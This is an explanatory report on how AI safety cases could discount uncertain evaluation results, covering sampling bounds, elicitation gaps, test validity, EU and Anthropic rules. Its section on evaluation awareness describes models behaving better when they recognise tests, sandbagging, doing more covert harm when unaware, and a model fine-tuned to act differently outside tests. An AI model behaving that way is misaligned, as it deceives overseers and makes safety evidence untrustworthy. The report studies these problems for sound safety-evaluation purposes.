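# Discounting uncertain evaluation results in AI safety cases

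## Safety cases, evaluation results and what a discount does

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and engineers now also write safety cases for aircraft, railways and self-driving cars. Since 2024 researchers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

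Much of the evidence in an AI model's safety case comes from evaluations, which test what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. An evaluation produces a number, and usually nobody knows well how far off that number might be. Some carbon crediting programmes have a similar problem when projects measure their emission reductions poorly, so they deduct a published percentage before issuing credits. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is a discount (also called a haircut), which is an explicit numerical reduction in the credit a favourable result receives, made because the result is uncertain.

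### From a top claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. One branch of it, simplified, runs like this:

- Top claim: deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Claim: the model would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, even with no safeguards in place.
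    - Claim: with the model's help, a technical non-expert still cannot find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker up.
      - Evaluation result: the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability-finding exercises.

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag tasks as proxies, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. Goemans and colleagues call this step "substitution", and it depends on a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. A further claim is that the evaluators got the model to show its full ability. Either claim could be false, and AI tests have many other kinds of uncertainty.

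The template has a number only near the bottom of its argument. Goemans and colleagues left the top claim qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues put a number at the top of their illustrative sketch, which treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million a year. But there is no known way to calculate that chance from a capture-the-flag score, so the argument has to rely on threat models and expert judgement to connect the two. Discounting the score therefore makes one step of the argument more cautious but doesn't change the steps above it.

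### Estimates, bounds, margins and thresholds

The best estimate is the value that the evidence most supports, with no allowance for caution. JCGM (2012), the joint committee that writes international guidance on measurement, assumes that the people measuring have already corrected for every significant systematic error they recognise. If evaluators know that a software fault wrongly failed the model on 5 tasks in 100, counting those tasks as passes is a correction, and it improves the best estimate. A discount is for the error that remains after such corrections.

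A confidence bound is a limit calculated so that, over repeated samples, it errs on the unsafe side at most a stated share of the time. The acceptance threshold is the value that a result must stay below, or above, for a claim to pass. A safety margin is a gap between the assessed value and the acceptable limit, kept to allow for error. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same term.

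Suppose a developer sends 300 independent harmful requests to a model behind safeguards, and the safeguards block all of them. The observed failure rate is 0 out of 300, so the best estimate of the true rate is zero.

Hardly anyone would conclude that the safeguards never fail. To see what the test does rule out, call the true failure rate p. The chance of blocking one request is 1 − p, and the chance of blocking 300 in a row is (1 − p)^300. If p were 5 percent, a clean run would be close to a miracle. If p were a tenth of a percent, a clean run would be the likely outcome. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen just 5 percent of the time:

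(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

Taking the 300th root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/300) = 0.9901, so p is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials and warn that seeing no harmful events in a few patients does not prove a drug harmless.

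Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, p is roughly 3/n, which is why statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works well above about 30 trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact equation to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent. A bound of 1 percent requires 299 prompts with no harmful outputs, and a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000.

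The 95 percent describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would produce no failures at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 percent, which would require an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before the test. The best estimate of the failure rate also depends on the method. The observed rate is zero, but Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, which assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before the test, gives 1 in 302, or about a third of a percent.

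The bound also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the 300 requests are independent, that they resemble what users will send, and that the graders would have noticed a failure. Kaur considers prompts that come in families of ten near-copies, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family. As a first approximation, Kaur estimates that this reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1.9, from 300 to about 158, and raises the bound to roughly 1.9 percent. On detection, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, similarly advises readers of a report of zero harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

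Percentage discounts can also fail when a test finds no failures. A rule that raised every measured failure rate by half would leave a rate of zero unchanged, so the developer with the smallest test and no failures would receive no penalty for its uncertainty. A workable discount has to lower even a perfect score. It could add a fixed number of percentage points to the failure rate, or take a percentage off the share of requests blocked, which here is 100 percent.

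### Three places where caution can enter

Suppose that the acceptance threshold for the safeguards is a failure rate of 2 percent.

The developer can adjust the result by replacing the best estimate of zero with the bound of 1 percent. The result passes because 1 percent is below 2 percent. A discount works the same way, except that a published rule sets the size of the adjustment, which can allow for more than sampling luck.

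Another option is to move the threshold and leave the result alone, as testing laboratories routinely do. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, gives the example of a product that must be stored at no more than 4.0 °C. The laboratory passes it only if the thermometer reads 4.0 °C minus the measurement uncertainty, or lower. JCGM calls the gap a guard band. Without one, an item that measures exactly at the limit passes despite having about a 50 percent chance of being over it. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, an item that passes has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being over the limit. UKAS calls a decision "worthless" if the laboratory ignored uncertainty at every stage.

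AI researchers have borrowed the idea. Goemans and colleagues suggest "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" in case evaluators fail to bring out everything a model can do, though they don't say how conservative is sufficient. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives a figure for one of its measures, the share of a model's predictions that name a category no longer present. The ceiling is 0.279, half the 0.558 that random guessing would score. That ceiling is a round fraction of the random-guessing score, whereas the guard band in JCGM's usual rule is a multiple of the measured uncertainty.

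The remaining option is to demand a higher confidence level. With 300 clean trials, moving from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the upper bound from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. The developer then needs 459 clean trials instead of 299 to get the bound below 1 percent. A regulator can also set a minimum quality of evidence and take results that meet it at face value. UKAS gives such a rule for vehicle weights, under which a vehicle passes if its measured weight is below 2,200 kg and the uncertainty is no more than 100 kg.

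Confidence can also apply to a whole claim rather than a single measurement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer can choose between making a strong claim with low confidence and a weaker claim with high confidence. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that is hard to be sure of. "The chance of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage" is weaker, but may warrant more confidence.

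### When a moved threshold equals an adjusted result

A fixed allowance for error, w, can be added to the measured failure rate, x, or subtracted from the threshold, T. The decisions are the same either way, because x + w ≤ T is equivalent to x ≤ T − w.

They are no longer equivalent once the allowance depends on the data, as a confidence bound does. Suppose the threshold for the 300 requests is 2 percent. One evaluator recalculates the 95 percent bound for each result. Another notes that the gap between the bound and the best estimate was about one point for a run with no failures, lowers the threshold to 1 percent, and compares best estimates with that.

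| Failures in 300 | Best estimate | 95% upper bound | Gap, in points | Bound against 2% | Best estimate against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 0.99 | pass | pass |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 1.24 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% | 1.42 | fail | pass |

After two failures, the evaluators disagree about the same model. They also diverge as the sample grows. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound would be 0.1 percent, but the moved threshold would still be a full percentage point stricter, so a developer judged by it would gain nothing from testing ten times as much. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper on approving manufacturing processes, proposes a margin that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data would halve it.

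Even when adjusting the result and moving the threshold are arithmetically equivalent, it matters which number the developer publishes. People tend to quote an adjusted result without saying that it was adjusted. A reader who sees "failure rate 1 percent" may compare it with another model's unadjusted 0.5 percent and choose the wrong model. If the threshold is moved instead, readers may not be able to tell whether a published limit of 1 percent means that society tolerates 1 percent, or that it tolerates 2 percent and someone has subtracted a point to allow for error. An evaluator who can't tell may add a second allowance, or the developer may skip its own in the mistaken belief that the limit already includes one. And if tests improve, nobody will know how far to relax the limit. The developer can easily avoid these problems by publishing the best estimate, the allowance and the original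 threshold separately.

### Which direction is cautious

A cautious reader of a safety case adjusts test results so that the model looks more dangerous than it did in the test. If the case claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the reader adjusts the measured ability upward. For example, if the model solves 20 percent of the hacking tasks and the danger threshold is 30 percent, the reader might treat the score as 26 percent. If the case claims that safeguards work, the reader adjusts their measured effect downward, and might treat safeguards that blocked 98 percent of harmful requests in a test as blocking 95 percent.

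*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires the evaluation to "lower-bound" how well the safeguards work, partly by using testers who are more competent on average than the novices the safeguards are meant to stop. It also requires the model that converts the test results into expected harm to estimate risk on the high side.

The calculation subtracts the risk that existed anyway from the risk once the assistant is available. If the existing risk is 10 units and the risk after deployment is 12, the increase is 2. An analyst who raises the 12 to 13 to be cautious, but also raises the 10 to 11, still gets an increase of 2. The cautious adjustment to the existing risk is downward, perhaps to 9, which makes the increase 4. A rule like "always round risks up" therefore can't be right for every input, because the cautious direction depends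 on how each number affects the claim.

The direction of a discount depends partly on which mistake people most want to avoid. JCGM describes a police radar with a 2 percent standard uncertainty on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If officers want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at a reading of about 107 km/h or more. This allowance protects the driver. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the allowance counts against the developer, and an unfavourable result gets no matching reduction for being uncertain.

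### A fixed number or a judgement

Clymer and colleagues repeatedly describe steps in their example as conservative, but leave the developer and its reviewers to decide how conservative each step should be. In measurement laboratories, by contrast, the parties normally state a decision rule before they compare the result with the requirement. JCGM defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how uncertainty will count towards acceptance or rejection. However, laboratories usually have a decent estimate of how wrong their instruments are, which evaluators of AI models often lack.

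Feakins and colleagues object in principle to a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into "hard standards", because a safety case is supposed to fit its system and change along with it. The same objection could apply to a discount rate written into a rulebook. But a developer that chooses its discount after seeing the score can choose one small enough for the score to still pass.

Should the adjustment for uncertainty be a number fixed and published in advance, or a judgement that developers and reviewers make case by case?

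## What is uncertain in an AI evaluation result

If evaluators can measure how far off a kind of test tends to be, a regulator can base its published discount rate on those measurements, much as a laboratory bases its guard band on the known uncertainty of its thermometer. Without such measurements, the regulator has to set the rate by judgement.

More testing reduces random error, which changes from one repeat of a test to the next and averages out over many repeats. It doesn't remove systematic error, which pushes every repeat the same way. Suppose a model can solve 28 percent of some class of hacking tasks, but clumsy prompts hold it to 20 percent. On a test of 100 tasks, the typical random error is 4 percentage points and the systematic error is 8. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 8.9 points. On a test of 10,000 tasks, the random error shrinks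 to 0.4 points but the total only falls to 8.0, leaving the evaluators very confident in a figure that is about 8 points too low.

An evaluation of an AI model can give a misleading result because of sampling luck, weak elicitation, a poor match between the test and real use, or the model detecting that it is being tested.

### Sampling error

The upper bound of about 1 percent after 300 clean requests is one way to express the uncertainty from sampling luck. Kaur proposes another, based on how far a clean result should change a reader's mind.

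Take two hypotheses about a model. Under the worse one, the model produces harmful output on a share p1 of the test requests. Under the better one, the share is p0. The chance of n clean results in a row is again (1 − p)^n, so dividing the worse hypothesis's chance by the better one's gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

The reader multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by this number. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the better hypothesis. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the most any single result could move the odds. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest evidence of safety the test can produce, so this ratio sets the ceiling for evidence of safety.

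A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, barely helps distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails once in 2,000. The worse model would handle all 520 without a failure 59 percent of the time, and the better model 77 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, so a reader who started at even odds would still give the worse rate a 44 percent chance after seeing the perfect score.

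The same clean result is strong evidence when the failure rates are ten times higher. A model that fails once in 100 requests would complete 520 requests without failing about once in 190 attempts, compared with about once in 14 for a model that fails once in 200. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.07.

| Worse rate | Better rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean results | Chance of the worse rate, starting from 50% |
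|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 49% |

Kaur also solves the formula for the number of prompts a test needs. If the better rate is half the worse, cutting the odds of the worse rate tenfold takes 458 clean prompts when the worse rate is 1 in 100, 4,602 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 when it is 1 in 10,000. A regulator can decide how strong the evidence must be by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. One who starts at even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want the odds cut a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts at 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

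All of this assumes that the trials are roughly independent. Near-copies of the same prompt break that assumption, and so does miscounting what a trial is. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which lists four harmful results among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses, and in one of the four cases only about half of the responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to calculate the failure rate per response. Adaptive testing is even easier to miscount, because an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, has run only one trial.

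Evaluators who account for similarity between questions can still get fairly narrow confidence intervals from short questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups to account for the similarity within each one. The 95 percent margin on single-try accuracy ranged from ±1.5 percentage points for the best models to ±4.4 for the weakest.

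Results on long tasks have much wider intervals because evaluators have few such tasks. METR (2026), an independent research organisation that tests frontier models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. If a model solved half of 38 independent tasks, the 95 percent margin would be about 16 percentage points either way. METR also reports "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. Estimating a horizon that long with precision requires tasks longer than 27 hours, each of which would take a skilled person more than three working days.

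Once the evaluators report the number of independent trials and the number of failures, a regulator can use a formula to calculate the allowance for sampling error and doesn't need to invent a discount rate.

### The elicitation gap

No such formula exists for the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in a test and what more skilled or better-funded testers could get it to do. The obvious way to measure it is to try harder and see how much the score rises.

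In March 2024, METR measured how much further training had improved GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including fixing broken servers, building small web services and making numerical estimates. They connected the model to a simple program that let it run a command, read the output and decide what to do next. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to be useful, completed 5 percent of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which had that training, completed 30 percent. The gain was about 26 points before rounding, roughly as much as METR saw from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

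METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and finally having the model propose eight actions at each step, with a second model choosing the best. The success rate rose another 8 points, to 38 percent. Both scores had a margin of 6 points either way, and the gain was not statistically significant.

METR said the results allow only "very approximate" estimates of how a model would perform after more elicitation, so they are weak support for an 8-point allowance for well-trained models. The researchers had picked some of the tasks because similar agents could already do them, which may have exaggerated the gains. On the other hand, they had no access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's restricted service, so a developer or a thief with the weights might have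 achieved much larger gains. The tasks also didn't focus on dangerous abilities. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results can't justify a discount for a 2026 model.

Kelly and colleagues provide more recent figures, but only for one kind of elicitation. They varied how much reasoning the models did before answering, and recorded how often a model got all 16 attempts right across a group of four similar questions. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised that share from 35 to 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 63 to 81 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6 Astra gained 2.5 percentage points, and Gemini 4 Neon showed no measurable gain.

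The effect also depended on the type of question. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 points on questions about images. A flat elicitation discount would therefore be far too small for some combinations of model and task and unnecessary for others. However, extra effort mostly made the models more consistent. Even at low effort, they nearly always got at least one of the 16 attempts right, so an attacker who can try repeatedly may gain less from extra reasoning than you would expect from these figures.

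Trying harder to draw out an AI model's abilities can only show the minimum gap between its measured and true ability, because somebody else might try harder still. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Tests for levels above the AI model's true ability never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The size of the error depends on the tests' sensitivity at each level, r. If r is constant, the chance that the estimate is more than d levels too low is e^(−rd). With a sensitivity of 2 per level, the estimate is more than one level too low 14 percent of the time and half a level too low on average.

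A regulator who knew r could convert that average shortfall directly into a discount, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution will usually be hard to quantify. Their assumption that the error runs in one direction is also slightly too simple. In its testing guide, METR tells evaluators to correct failures that a developer could easily fix, and warns that those who excuse too many failures this way will overestimate the model.

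Kaur suggests a more practical way to get a number. Let q1 be the chance that a whole red-teaming campaign, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds against a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, q1 is 90 percent and q0 is 10 percent, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same when the worse failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If q0 were 85 percent, a failed campaign would multiply the odds by only two thirds. Red teams usually publish q1, which is no use without q0.

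To estimate q1, the testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. They run their campaign on it and count how often they elicit the ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report that rate. If they did, the elicitation discount could be based on some data, at least for abilities that some existing model is known to have.

There may be no such model at the frontier. METR ran Mythos 5 on its 38 hard tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't get one. It judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely on past trends and some information from Anthropic as well as the tasks. Adding a percentage to the test score would not have fixed this, because METR lacked tasks hard enough to find the limit of the model's ability.

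### Validity and consistency

Even a precise score from a model performing at its full ability can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. One reason is that tests usually measure how often a model is right on a single attempt, while many real jobs need it to be right every time.

Humanity's First Exam shows how much scores fall when a model must be right every time. The benchmark has 136 groups of four similar questions. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers per question and used them to calculate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right on four attempts each. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single attempt, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 attempts had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29 points behind on all 16.

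The 97 percent figure is not enough to calculate the 86 percent figure. If every attempt had an independent 97 percent chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because the failures cluster. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating the test reduces the random error from answers that vary between attempts. It does not help with questions that the model always gets wrong, and a test that omits such a question will not reveal the problem however many times it is repeated.

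The 11-point drop can't be used directly as a discount either. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam makes models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary easy questions. The size of the drop also depends on the number of attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6 percent on one attempt, 93.8 percent when four attempts at the same question all had to be right, and 80.5 percent when all 16 did. Anyone writing a safety case would have to state how many attempts its claim covers.

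A discount would also have to depend on whether success or failure is the dangerous outcome. If safeguards must hold every time, single-attempt accuracy makes them look too good. If an attacker needs a model to write only one working exploit and can check whether it works, the chance of at least one success matters more than consistency. In Humanity's First Exam, the top 12 models got at least one of 16 attempts right in over 99 percent of groups. Lowering scores for inconsistency would therefore be a mistake in the exploit case, because it would make a capable model look safer.

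The match between the test questions and real use is harder to measure. Kaur compared two red-teaming benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, scoring textual similarity from 0 to 1. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and under 0.06 against the real queries. But red-teaming prompts are supposed to differ from ordinary queries. A misuse case most needs a comparison with real attacks, and Kaur points out that no large public collection of them exists.

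A test with no failures puts no limit on the real failure rate without some assumption linking the test to real use. Suppose safeguards fail on every request in a particular dialect and on no others. If the test contains no requests in that dialect but half of real requests are in it, the failure rate will be zero in the test and 50 percent in use.

Evaluators can't rely on human intuition to judge which tasks a model will find difficult. Across 19 types of question in the pool that Kelly and colleagues drew on, the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models struggled to count objects in pictures. The exact correlation isn't very reliable, because the researchers had chosen all the questions for making models fail. Still, the pattern is a problem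 for arguments that infer a model's ability to carry out a real attack from its performance on exercises that people of a certain skill can do.

A developer could measure the mismatch between the test and real use after release by comparing failure rates in the two. But it has to write the safety case before release. At that point it can test its model on variations of the questions, but it has no data on differences that nobody thought to test.

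### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will be better than its behaviour outside tests. Also, if a model deliberately holds back on a test of dangerous abilities, its measured ability will be too low.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the more detailed attempts to measure models' awareness of being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the users and the computer system. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, then examined whether the models had recognised that they were being tested.

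The researchers first searched the transcripts for unprompted mentions that the model might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts contained one in 27 percent of cases, or 36 percent when it reasoned before acting. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 13 and 17 percent. GPT-5's transcripts contained none, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

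They also measured how well models could recognize a test when asked. In one version, they showed a model two transcripts, one from the institute's own everyday use of a coding assistant and one from the simulation, and asked which was the test. In another, they asked the model at the end of a transcript whether it had just been evaluated. The models could hardly tell the difference when the simulation used ordinary coding tasks, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time. The models could tell the difference when the simulation used the sabotage scenarios, and they often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive.

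Souly and colleagues separate a model's awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, since anyone testing how a model behaves in a rare, high-stakes situation has to put it in one.

A model can become better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for the previous model. It mentioned its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A discount based on how often the model mentions being tested would have shrunk even though the model recognized tests more often.

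Anthropic has since started to examine internal activity, and investigators read that of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, while the model worked. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that level, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Help Net Security reported in November that the model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

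cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common the awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. A discount would need exactly that estimate. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1 percent of tests, and awareness affected 43 percent of them. If awareness made no difference to whether the model misbehaved, the rate without it would still be 1 percent. If it was the only thing preventing misbehaviour in all of those cases, the rate would be 44 percent. Nothing in the prevalence figure helps to choose between these.

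Some experiments at least show the direction of the error. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. This means that the models' awareness made the test results too favourable.

The effect of evaluation awareness varies a great deal even within one model. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) collected 500 responses from the open model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 35 percent of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43 percent when its reasoning mentioned a possible test of its abilities, and 80 percent when it mentioned a possible test of its safety.

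Part of that difference comes from the requests themselves, because some requests provoke both suspicion and refusal. Giving every request equal weight narrows the gap between no awareness and safety-related awareness from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning to see whether they caused the change, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which sentences made the model comply more, so that experiment is hard to use. They had also picked the 55 requests because those produced the most awareness. An evaluator couldn't apply either gap to another model or set of requests.

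More trials don't reduce this error, because every trial contains it. A model might recognise every test, never misbehave when it does, and misbehave 5 percent of the time in real use. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 percent after 300 clean trials and 0.001 percent after 300,000, but the real rate would still be 5 percent. In Kaur's formula, p1 equals p0 because this model and a safe one have the same failure rate under test, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however large n is.

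*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version. If a model's behaviour can depend on any signal that distinguishes tests from real use, then models that behave differently in real use can produce identical results on every finite set of behavioural tests. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small open model's behaviour depend on such a signal. The proof shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are. It also doesn't rule out evidence from outside the test, such as measurements of the model's internal activity.

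### The data behind each error

| Source of error | Data available | Random or systematic | Could data set the size of a discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Number of independent trials and number of failures | Random | Yes, by formula |
| Elicitation gap | Gains from extra effort on particular models; success rates on positive controls, which laboratories rarely publish | Mostly systematic, usually making the model look less capable | Partly, for methods that somebody has tried |
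| Validity and consistency | Repeated attempts and varied questions; little data on how tests compare with real attacks | Both: answers vary between attempts, but a mismatch with real use is systematic | For consistency, yes; for the match with real use, seldom before release |
| Evaluation awareness | How often models mention or detect tests; a few experiments on how awareness changes behaviour | Systematic, usually making the model look safer | Not yet: the direction has some support, but the size varies widely |

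## What AI rules and company frameworks ask for

European Union rules already call for AI developers to allow for errors like these, but don't specify by how much. The *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

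### The margin in the European code

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer decides whether each risk is acceptable by first dividing it into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. A hacking tier, for example, might start where a model solves 30 percent of a set of tasks. The developer then compares the model with the tiers, "incorporating a safety margin", and under Measure 4.2 can go ahead only if the risk is still acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

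The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take these uncertainties into account:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model gains abilities after the test.
- The assessment may be wrong. The Code's examples are weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".
- The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

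If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, that would count as an assessment error, although Measure 4.1 doesn't mention it. The reference to past accuracy is the most useful part of the list for anyone who wants a number, because a developer could check its earlier estimates against what happened later.

But the Code gives no number or formula for the margin. Suppose two developers have models that each solve 20 percent of the hacking tasks, and the tier starts at 30 percent. One adds a margin of 5 points, gets 25 percent and releases its model. The other adds 12 points, gets 32 percent and holds its model back. Each could defend its margin as appropriate, and Measure 4.1 provides no way to decide between them.

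Some developers won't have a scale to add points to, because Measure 3.4 lets them estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or place it on a grid of probability and impact. Adding a margin to "moderate" could probably only mean moving up to the next level.

Before releasing a model, a developer normally has to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 at least requires the report to include "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. Officials could therefore compare margins across companies and question a company whose margin was unusually small. The public mostly can't make these comparisons, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The Code also doesn't expressly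 require developers to state the size of the margin in the framework they file beforehand, so a developer could choose the size after seeing the scores.

The Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and they can comply with the law without following the Code. For those who follow the Code, what counts as "appropriate" in practice will depend on which margins the AI Office accepts.

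### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) included a numerical margin, which the company no longer uses. The policy sorted models into safety levels and committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model's abilities outran the protections for its level. Because testing takes time, a model that passed one test could be well past the danger point by the next, so Anthropic needed tests that would give a warning before a model reached the next level.

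Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" and promised to test after every fourfold increase, as well as every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvements in training methods. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the training methods quadruples effective compute.

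Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and its next test is due at 396. It triggers that test with room to grow by about half before the danger point, so training can continue while the evaluators finish their work. But if the real buffer is only threefold, the danger point is at 300 units, and the model can cross it between the two tests without anyone noticing.

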